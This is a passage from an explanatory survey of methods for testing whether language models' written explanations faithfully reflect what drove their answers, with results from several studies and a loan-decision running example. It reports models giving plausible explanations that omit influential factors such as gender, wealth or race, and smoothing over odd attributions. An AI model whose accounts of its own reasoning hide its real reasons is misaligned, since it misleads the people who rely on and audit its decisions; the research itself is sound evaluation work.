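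The computed methods used far more tokens, so the researchers also tested a hybrid called Ellmer. It collects the model's own scores under three prompts, keeps the features that most often rank near the top, and gets its result by running the computed methods only on those. Ellmer was nearly as faithful as the full methods and used far fewer tokens. The paper gives the reduction as up to a factor of ten in one place and as ten to a hundred in another. Ellmer could miss a feature that influences the model but that the model never names. For example, if religion affected a loan decision but all three prompted lists left it out, Ellmer might never test it.

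*In-Context Explainers* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches differently, by asking GPT models which features mattered most to another model's outputs. The prompt contained a small number of altered inputs, typically 16, each paired with the other model's output. The answers were about as faithful as those of established attribution methods. These examples gave the GPT models real measurements of the other model's behavior, which a model explaining its own decision usually lacks.

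### Attributions for the explanation itself

The explanation is also a model output, so an analyst can compute which parts of the application influenced its wording. If the decision depended mainly on the debt ratio while the explanation depended mainly on the payment record, the two probably had different sources.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, turned this idea into a measure called CC-SHAP. They compute Shapley values for the answer and for every token of the explanation. To make these comparable, they divide each value by the total size of all the values:

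rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|.

They average the results over the explanation's tokens and take the cosine similarity between the answer's pattern and the explanation's. A score of 1 means the patterns match, and −1 means they are opposite.

Suppose the debt ratio, income and choir have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the decision, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in the explanation. The cosine similarity is 0.84, which looks high even though the choir's share is four times as large in the explanation as in the decision. Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, is 0.5.

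Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on five tasks, with 100 examples of each. For explanations written after the answer on the sentence-pair task, average CC-SHAP scores ranged only from −0.11 to 0.18. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the versions without chat training. CC-SHAP agreed most often with tests that insert words into the input and check whether the explanation mentions them. Computing CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example.

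The two researchers say that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, a model could decline an applicant because of her debt ratio and then write that the ratio was comfortably low. The decision and the explanation would both depend on the ratio, so the score could be high even though the explanation was false. Self-consistency may not be necessary either. To write "Her singing in a choir played no part", a model has to draw on the mention of the choir. If the sentence is true, the decision did not draw on that mention, so an accurate explanation lowers the score.

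Admoni and colleagues scaled the approach up to more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models, using LIME and integrated gradients to save time. They sampled five explanations for each answer. On one set of commonsense questions, with LIME and the larger model, the rank correlation with the answer averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. Their cosine similarities were almost the same, at 0.08 and 0.09. Self-consistency was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

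They then trained the models to prefer the best explanation over the worst. On the same questions, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Training on only the best explanations lowered it to 0.11. People rated the explanations about equally plausible before and after the preference training, averaging 2.92 and 2.88 out of 3, so readers would probably not have noticed any improvement.

It is harder to tell whether the explanations became more faithful, because the gains mostly disappeared when the researchers trained with one attribution method and measured with another. On nearly 11,000 questions, LIME and integrated gradients agreed on the best of five explanations only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance. Some of the spread between "best" and "worst" could also be noise in the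 attributions. Either way, a bank that selected explanations by their LIME scores could not assume that another method would rank the same ones highest.

### Putting attributions into prose

Few loan applicants could make sense of a SHAP value of +0.135, so researchers increasingly compute attributions first and then have a language model explain them in prose. Often a conventional classifier makes the decision, so the language model is explaining a decision it did not make, but it has measurements to work from.

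*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies this approach to German credit data. The language model receives the applicant's details, typical values for accepted applicants and the three features with the largest SHAP values. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to a rejected applicant that the most important factor was the 48-month loan term, compared with an average of around 18 months for approved applicants. It also wrote that the applicant's credit history had counted in their favour.

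People can use written explanations of feature attributions more easily than a table of numbers. In a clinical study, *NEURON* (2026), written explanations based on SHAP scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, against 0.56 for the SHAP values alone. The explanations mentioned features that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP weight. This shows that the text includes the important features, but not that it describes their effects correctly.

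He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, check for errors in the order of importance, the direction of effect and the value. One of their examples, a text about a student's predicted results, contains all three. It gives the student's figure for going out as 5 instead of 4, reverses the effect of weekend drinking, and swaps the importance of going out and past failures.

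Some errors follow from what the language model expects to be true. *How good is my story?* (2024) had models write explanations of SHAP tables that had been altered, which made some of the effects counter-intuitive. The models made the most errors about a student's past class failures, whose effect would be hard to explain if more failures seemed to help. The errors tended to make the effects more intuitive, which suggests that the models were correcting what looked unreasonable. This is a serious problem for an audit, because a strange attribution may be the most important finding. If the bank's table shows that singing in a choir pushed the bank's model towards refusal, a language model may play that down or reverse it, making the decision look more sensible than it was.

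Written explanations can also treat groups of people differently. Van den Bulck and colleagues excluded attributes such as sex, age and race from the classifiers and varied whether the language model was given them. When it was, its explanations covered less or were more negative for some groups, particularly those that have historically faced discrimination. Withholding the attributes mostly removed these differences. Differences in accuracy remained because certain feature values prompted plausible but false statements, and those values were more common in some groups. A more faithful language model solved the accuracy problem but not the differences in coverage and tone.

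Software can catch many of the errors by checking the text against the SHAP table. In He and Martens's system, one language model extracts the order, direction and value of each feature from the text, and a simple program compares them with the table. The model that wrote the text then revises it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of checking and revision reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90%.

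The check covers only what the table contains. For example, the text might include the claim that a 48-month term suggests the applicant struggles to manage money. It would still pass if the order, direction and value were right, even though no one has measured whether the classifier made that inference. The check also doesn't test the SHAP values themselves, so if they were calculated using impossible loans or an unsuitable baseline, the text will repeat the mistake.

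## Testing whether an explanation names what changed the answer

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the input, without computing feature attributions. If the answer changes, they know what caused the change and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Inserting a word

The best-known test of this kind is the Counterfactual Test, introduced in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023). A model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then insert a word into the question and run the model again from scratch. If the answer changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation fails the test.

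Siegel and colleagues (2025) give two examples from Qwen2.5-72B, which had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence describes a teacher in a museum warning her students about their behaviour and asking them to be quiet, and the second states that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 100%. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", it switched to "contradiction" with a probability of 97.2%. Its new explanation was that a request for quiet contradicts the idea of the class exultantly enjoying the trip. This explanation passes the test because it mentions "exultantly", the word that changed the answer.

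In the other example, the first sentence has an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the second has him outdoors. The model chose "neutral" with a probability of 99.8%, explaining that he might be sweeping inside a building. The researchers then inserted "greyish" before "building". The model switched to "entailment" with a probability of 93.8%, explaining that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This explanation fails because it does not mention "greyish". The model used the sweeping to justify both answers, and someone who saw only the second explanation would have little reason to doubt it.

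Atanasova and colleagues tested small models trained on human explanations. They inserted random words and trained a second model to pick words likely to change the answer. In the worst combination of model and dataset, the second model found, for 46.4% of examples, a word that changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation. Including the random words raised the highest figure to 59.0%. A longer search could have produced higher figures, because an example counted if the search found at least one such word. Explanations left out answer-changing words more often when the words were random than when the second model chose them, perhaps because the random words were rarer in the dataset.

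To turn the test into a score, let cᵢ be 1 if insertion i changed the answer and 0 if it did not, and let mᵢ be 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention:

CT = Σ mᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ.

The score depends on which insertions are counted in the denominator. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a version that divides the failures by all insertions, including those that did not change the answer, and subtracts the result from 1. If only 100 of 1,000 insertions change the answer, a model that never mentions any inserted word scores 0.90 on that version but 0 with the formula above.

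### Why repeating the input scores perfectly

The formula above has a different weakness. A model could score 1 by repeating its whole input as its explanation, because the explanation would then include every inserted word. Siegel and colleagues show this with a hypothetical model that picks its answers at random and repeats its input. It gets a perfect score even though its explanations contain no information about which words mattered, since none did.

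They saw something similar in their 2024 experiments with Llama 2. The table shows the largest model's scores when it answered before explaining. They designed the second score, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), to fix the problem.

| Task | Counterfactual Test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how two sentences relate | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Commonsense questions with five options | 0.76 | 0.08 |
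| Picking the nonsensical sentence | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The commonsense questions had the best score on the original test and the worst on the new one. The explanations for these questions were long and repeated much of the question, so they usually mentioned the inserted word whether or not it had affected the answer.

The CCT measures whether explanations mention a word more often when it had a larger effect. The size of the effect is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after the insertion, P and Q:

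d = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. For "exultantly" it is 0.97 and for "greyish" 0.94. The score is the correlation between mentions and effects:

CCT = Σ (mᵢ − m̄)(dᵢ − d̄) / √[Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²],

where m̄ and d̄ are averages. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means that mentions are unrelated to effects. The random model that repeats its input gets no credit, because its mentions never vary. (Strictly, the formula gives 0/0.)

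Using distances also fixes a problem that Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024. The original test counts a word only if it changes which answer is most likely. It can therefore count a word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but may miss one that raises it from 1% to 49%, which is a far larger effect.

Because many commercial models withhold these probabilities, the 2025 study introduced phi-CCT, which replaces the distance d with the simple record c of whether the answer changed:

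phi-CCT = corr(m, c).

Across all the models and prompts in the study, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original test accounted for 9%. Cases like the move from 1% to 49% were evidently too rare to affect this result much. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a version of phi-CCT for single examples as a training signal.

### A worked example

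Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 insertions in loan applications, of which 100 change the decision.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Decision unchanged | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The Counterfactual Test uses only the top row and gives 60/100 = 0.60. For two yes-or-no variables, the correlation simplifies to

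phi-CCT = (60 × 810 − 90 × 40) / √(100 × 900 × 150 × 850) = 0.42.

The explanations mention 60% of the inserted words that changed the decision and 10% of those that did not, so a mentioned word is more likely to have changed the decision than an unmentioned one. But a loan officer who sees an inserted word in an explanation cannot conclude that it changed the decision, because only 60 of the 150 mentioned words did.

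Phi-CCT also depends on how often insertions change the decision, which depends largely on the words the auditor chooses. If the explanations still mentioned 60% of the words that changed the decision and 10% of the others, phi-CCT would be 0.52 if half the insertions changed the decision, but 0.16 if only 10 in 1,000 did. Two auditors could therefore report very different scores for the same bank's model just because one inserted blander words.

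The length of the explanations also affects the scores. Suppose the auditor asks for comprehensive explanations, and they mention 85% of the words that mattered and 30% of the others. The Counterfactual Test score rises from 0.60 to 0.85, but phi-CCT falls from 0.42 to 0.34, because unnecessary mentions lower it sharply when most insertions don't change the answer.

Siegel and colleagues designed a third score, F-AUROC, to avoid both problems. They ask for explanations at several levels of detail and plot a point for each level. The horizontal axis shows the share of harmless words mentioned, and the vertical axis shows the share of influential words mentioned. They add the corners (0, 0) for mentioning nothing and (1, 1) for mentioning everything, draw the outermost line through the points, and measure the area under it. With the points (0.10, 0.60) and (0.30, 0.85), the area is 0.82. A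 model that mentions words regardless of their effect scores 0.5, and one that mentions every influential word and no harmless ones scores 1. How common influential words are does not affect the score, because each axis shows a share within its own group.

### Results from 75 models

The 2025 study covered the same three tasks as the Llama 2 experiments, with 20,000 word insertions for each task. The researchers put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, then kept the 5% of insertions that another model judged most natural. Most had little effect. On the task of picking the nonsensical sentence, only 1.4% changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer.

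Within each model family, larger models scored higher. All the scores also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC followed it most closely. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) similarly found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and its success rate when models had to rewrite the input so that their own answer would change.

Siegel and colleagues warn against reading too much into this encouraging result. Commonsense tasks may have only one natural route to the answer. If so, a capable model that solves them as people do will give accurate reasons by writing what a person would write. Its explanations could become unreliable once its real reasons differed from respectable ones, as when religion affected the loan decisions described earlier. The study did not cover such cases, which matter most to auditors.

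As the worked example suggests, asking for concise explanations appeared to make Qwen2.5-72B more faithful on both the CCT and phi-CCT. When the researchers separated the two kinds of mention, they found that longer explanations included more words that changed the answer and more words that didn't. Changing the length therefore mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Larger models made fewer errors of both kinds.

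Explaining before answering did not make explanations more faithful on these tasks, and it typically did not improve accuracy either. The researchers suggest that the two findings are connected, since a model that doesn't need to reason in advance may gain nothing from explaining first. In the earlier Llama 2 results, putting the explanation first lowered the largest model's CCT from 0.41 to 0.30 on sentence pairs but raised it from 0.17 to 0.24 on nonsensical sentences. The two smaller models' scores moved in the same directions. A bank therefore has no good reason to expect that asking for the explanation first will make explanations of simple decisions more faithful. It is still unclear whether doing so would help with decisions that require several steps of working.

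### Changing concepts instead of words

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues change whole concepts, such as religion or gender, rather than single words. A loan application may convey an applicant's religion or gender through several words at once, and a decision that depended on either would worry more people than one that depended on the word "greyish".

In one example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the genders but kept the ages and personal qualities the same. The model again chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations referred to age and personal traits, sometimes praising the older candidate's experience, but never to gender.

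In the full method, a second language model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version. The effect of a concept is the average, over the changed versions x′, of

Σ P(y | x′) × log [P(y | x′) / P(y | x)],

where the sum again runs over the answers y. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the change leaves the model's probabilities as they were. GPT-4o also judges how often the explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two numbers across its concepts. Because a question may contain only a few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that borrows information from the other questions.

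One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is who is "generally incompetent".

| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Cited by GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
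| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected its answers most. It scored −0.34 on the question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although it also almost never cited a concept that had a considerable effect on its answers.

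Both models nearly always answered that the question could not be settled, and gave its ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, both often chose the man asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Mentioning wealth seems to have made the models cautious, probably because of safety training, but their explanations did not reveal this. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was the rich one, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him.

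The researchers tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest and weakest model has the highest score in both columns, contrary to the trend with size in the word-insertion study. The intervals overlap so much that this may be due to chance, but the results don't show that larger models are more faithful on questions like these.

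A single score also doesn't show which kinds of failure occur. On the social questions, GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the influence of safety training, while GPT-3.5's more often hid social bias. An employer might well consider hidden social bias worse, even though GPT-3.5 had the higher score.

In one medical question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's choice of treatment more than any other concept, with an effect of 0.32. Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

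### Whether the reasons are enough

All these experiments test whether a factor was necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. Such tests can miss real reasons. Suppose an applicant has very high debts and a recent default, and either alone would lead the bank's model to refuse her. Removing only one doesn't change the decision, so both look irrelevant. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own tests.

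In the complementary test, for sufficiency, researchers keep one factor, remove the others and see whether the answer stays the same. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran both tests on three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning. In one task, the models matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 attributes, to one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. The models listed, in order, the three factors they said had influenced them most. The researchers ran each changed input three times.

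| | Choosing an adviser | Rating risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The stated reasons were informative but incomplete. For the adviser task, the last two rows probably make them look worse than they were, because those rows compare the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed factors with the lowest-scoring of three named ones. With only three runs per factor, chance could have affected those scores considerably. On average, the three named factors were about as necessary (0.58) as the three strongest unnamed ones (0.56), which the researchers had picked for their high scores.

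GPT-5.4 left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score less often when it reasoned more. From no reasoning to the highest level, the rate fell from 76% to 40% for advisers and from 25% to 3% for risk ratings. The order in which it listed factors did not improve as steadily.

A written explanation usually contains more than a list of factors, so Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test the whole text. They have a model answer a question and explain its answer. They then give the model only the explanation and have it write other inputs that the explanation could fit. The model answers those inputs, and the researchers compare its new answers with the original. If the explanation contains enough information to account for the original answer, the new answers should match it.

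For example, a model might explain refusing a loan by writing that debt repayments exceed 40% of income. If it then writes an application with repayments at 42% and approves it, the explanation left something out. How much this matters depends on who applies. If the model refuses everyone above 45% and nearly all of the bank's indebted applicants are above that level, the explanation is almost sufficient. Among applicants between 40% and 45%, it may be close to useless. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that unless an explanation fully determines the model's answer, it can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another.

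Letting the model generate the alternative inputs favours it, because it produces cases that it treats as fitting its explanation. Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient, and sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy. Whether larger models appear more faithful therefore depends on the test. A larger model may be better at mentioning an influential word but still not write an explanation that accounts for its answer.

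"Sufficient" can also have a weaker meaning. In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) count an explanation as sufficient if it supports the correct answer, and find that much shorter explanations often still do. An explanation can meet that standard without stating what led the model to its answer.

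### Objections to changing the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests of this kind suit language models badly, partly because a model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose 2% of the decisions in the worked example would have changed on a second run without any insertion. About 20 of the 100 changes would then be accidental. If the explanations mentioned the inserted word in two of those 20 cases, they mentioned it in 58 of the 80 changes that the insertion caused, so the true rate would be 72.5% instead of 60%.

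Phi-CCT does not remove this error, because it uses the same record of changed answers. The CCT is less vulnerable to it because it compares probabilities instead of single sampled answers. Siegel and colleagues reduced the error by always taking the model's most likely answer, and Matton and colleagues reduced it by collecting 50 responses per question. Researchers with enough computing time can largely answer this objection.

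Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's answer. The change from "building" to "greyish building" may have worked the same way, and the particular word may have mattered little. When Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, the risk rating still changed about 31% of the time. The rating changed 71% of the time when they replaced the passage the model had ranked first with one describing a contrasting kind of risk. Some substitutes may have been milder than the originals, but wording alone could still account for a good part of the measured effect.

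None of the correlational scores separates the effect of a word's meaning from the effect of disturbing the text, but a control with harmless rewordings can. It is debatable whether an explanation is unfaithful if it omits a comma that changed the decision. If a comma led a model to refuse a loan, nobody would expect the model to report it, but "her debts are too high" would still be an incomplete account of the refusal. Either way, the bank would want to know that a comma can change the decision.

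Altered inputs can also be unnatural, as they can be with feature attributions, and a model may refuse to answer them. Even after Siegel and colleagues filtered their insertions, one sentence stated that the yen is "silently used" in Japan. The questions that Matton and colleagues rewrote and the valid replacement values that Pawar and colleagues used are more realistic. But Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that text written by a language model can contain hidden patterns that other models pick up. Overlapping details, such as a loan's grade and sub-grade, also remain a problem.

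Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, as ChatGPT may have done when it still rated a film review positive after its words of praise were removed. They accept that this can be evidence against an explanation that attributes the rating to those words. Sufficiency tests help distinguish this case from one in which several reasons would each have been enough, but they can make the inputs less natural. For example, to test one attribute of a client, Pawar and colleagues replaced the other 17 with "[UNKNOWN]".

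The newer scores share another weakness with the original test because both rely on software that searches the explanation for the inserted word. The software counts "her singing in a choir is irrelevant" as a mention of the choir and can miss a synonym. Matton and colleagues avoid this by having a language model judge what each explanation implies. Siegel and colleagues tried something similar and found that it might introduce other errors.

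Parcalabescu and Frank raise a more basic objection, that many such tests, including their own CC-SHAP, measure only self-consistency. Better scores and more realistic changes do not solve this problem. The tests can show that religion changed a loan decision and that the explanation left it out, but not how the model arrived at the decision or the explanation.

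## Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's other answers

Suppose a loan officer reads that the bank's model refused an applicant because debt repayments take 43% of her income. The officer would probably expect the model to approve a similar applicant whose repayments take 20%. If it does, the officer has learned something about the model from the explanation. If it refuses that applicant too, the explanation was misleading, even if it sounded sensible.

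Simulatability is how well an observer who has read a model's explanation can predict the model's answers to other inputs. The observer can be a person or another language model. In the usual design, the observer predicts the model's answer to a related input once without the explanation and once with it. The prediction without the explanation is a baseline, needed because models often give similar inputs the same answer, so an observer can do fairly well without any explanation.

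### An early test without a baseline

GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a test around such cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their answers to general-knowledge questions and their choices between two replies to an online post. Language models then wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation. Human judges decided which answer the explanation implied for the general-knowledge questions. GPT-4 did this for the choices between replies, because it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers dropped questions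 for which the explanation implied no answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer.

| Task | Model | Precision, reasons before the answer | Precision, reasons after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| General knowledge | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | GPT-3.5 | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| Choosing a reply | GPT-4 | 93.0% | 91.5% |

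The researchers expected reasons given before the answer to be more precise, because the model conditions its answer on them, but found no clear difference.

When there are only two possible answers, guessing would give a precision of 50%, and a reader who knew only the model's first answer might do much better than that. The study did not measure how well people would have predicted without the explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to the 80% precision.

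The study also tested explanations that should have been bad. For questions that a model had answered correctly, the researchers made it justify the wrong answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so these forced justifications predicted the model's other answers less accurately than a coin toss would.

Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. They compared four explanations for each question, because each of the two models gave one before its answer and one after. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.012. Noisy ratings can't explain this, because different raters' scores correlated at 0.388. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make its behaviour more predictable.

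### Normalised gain

Write A₀ for the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ for the accuracy with it. The simplest measure of an explanation's value is A₁ − A₀. This is hard to compare across models, because an observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide by the room for improvement:

normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

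The tests of assigned roles and reasoning effort described earlier used this percentage scale. A gain of 1 means that observers predicted every answer correctly with the explanations, 0 means that the explanations made no difference overall, and a negative value means that observers did better without them.

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so the gain is

(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 = 0.347.

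Out of 1,000 predictions, about 275 would be wrong without the explanations and about 180 with them. This is a net reduction of roughly a third, as an explanation can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Normalising can change how models rank. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations raised observers' accuracy by 7.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 7.4. But observers found Opus easier to predict without explanations, so its normalised gain is higher, at 28.4% against 26.8%.

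### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models that were current in early 2026, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets contain records of people, with 8 to 13 features each. The models predicted heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000, and whether a bank customer would take up a savings product. The seventh dataset consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

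The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of inputs from each dataset, or 7,000 in total. For the six sets of records, they paired existing records that differed in at most two features, rather than inserting words or having a model rewrite the text. In one pair, the first record describes a young woman with a bachelor's degree and an entry-level job, and the second differs only in describing a man with a postgraduate degree. Pairing existing records avoids impossible cases, such as an executive on an entry-level salary, which appeared when the researchers tried changing one concept at a time.

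Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first record, the tested model's answer to it, and the second record. It then predicted the tested model's answer to the second record, with and without the explanation. The table shows the average results for seven of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

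| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
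| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain. Gains rose steadily with size in the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no clear pattern. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models produce poor explanations of themselves and that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of ability.

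These figures measure how well observers predict the model's answers, whether or not those answers are right. On the six datasets with known outcomes, GPT-5.2 was correct only about 67% of the time, and its explanations helped observers predict both its mistakes and its correct answers.

The models also stated their confidence as high, medium or low. Explanations given with high confidence raised the observers' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for low confidence. Yet the high-confidence answers were correct less often, 57% of the time against 68%. A bank could perhaps use stated confidence as a rough sign of how informative an explanation is, but on these tasks it was a poor sign of whether the answer was right.

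### Moral dilemmas and misleading explanations

The average gain across models was 42.8% on the diabetes records but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For some models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain on these questions was −30.4% (95% confidence interval −44.9% to −17.4%).

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. Each group consists of two doctors, an executive and one other person. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier. Claude appealed to a principle of not actively harming others, and GPT-5.2 explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people.

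The researchers then swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. The stated principles applied exactly as before, but both models now chose to swerve. In both versions they chose the option that killed the men. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part. Still, a reader who believed either explanation would have predicted the second answer wrongly.

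Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the ten models they report. The definition does not require the observers to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct wrong predictions rather than caused them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one such explanation when it predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000. The explanation cited her occupation as the dominant factor and discussed the gender pay gap, but did not mention race or marital status. When the woman was Black and divorced, with the same job, education and hours, the model predicted that she earned less.

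Most misleading explanations were not like this. On the income task, observers were misled about equally often whether or not the pair differed in race, sex or age. The largest effect was in the breast cancer data, where highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the records differed in radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the failures occurred because the models had difficulty describing how they used relevant medical or economic details, and that there was little sign of an attempt to hide social bias.

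### What the average can hide

A good average does not rule out a serious failure in a small group of cases. Suppose the bank's model had GPT-5.2's scores, and its decisions in 20 of every 1,000 pairs of applications depended on religion, which the explanations never mentioned. Even if observers got all 20 wrong, those would be only 20 of the 180 errors that remain after reading the explanations, and the bank would still measure a gain of about 35%.

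An explanation can also help an observer predict a model's answers even when it gives the wrong cause. In real records, related features tend to change together. If a model relied on a loan's sub-grade but its explanation cited the grade, an observer would usually still predict correctly, because a loan with a different grade also has a different sub-grade. Changing one feature at a time would show which one the model used, but it would also create impossible loans.

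The size of the gain depends on the observer. Without explanations, all five observers predicted too many changes. When the tested model gave the same answer to both records, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Some of the benefit came from correcting the observers' tendency to overpredict changes, and a better observer has less to gain. The normalised gain was about 23% to 24% for the two strongest observers and 33% to 36% for the other three, but this comparison is rough because the two strongest made far fewer predictions.

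Randomness in the tested models explains only part of the remaining error. Even an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would reach a gain of only 77.8%, because the model sometimes gives a different one. Its actual gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has another source. (Mayne and colleagues also swapped explanations between models, to find out whether a model's own explanations contain anything that another model couldn't have supplied.)

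It is less clear how far the results extend beyond short records with two possible answers. The prompts listed a handful of features and asked for the most important ones, a favourable setting for an explanation. When Mayne and colleagues tried written questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. They had no results for longer free-text answers. The tasks also gave models no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, so the gains may not carry over to situations with such an incentive.

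### People as observers

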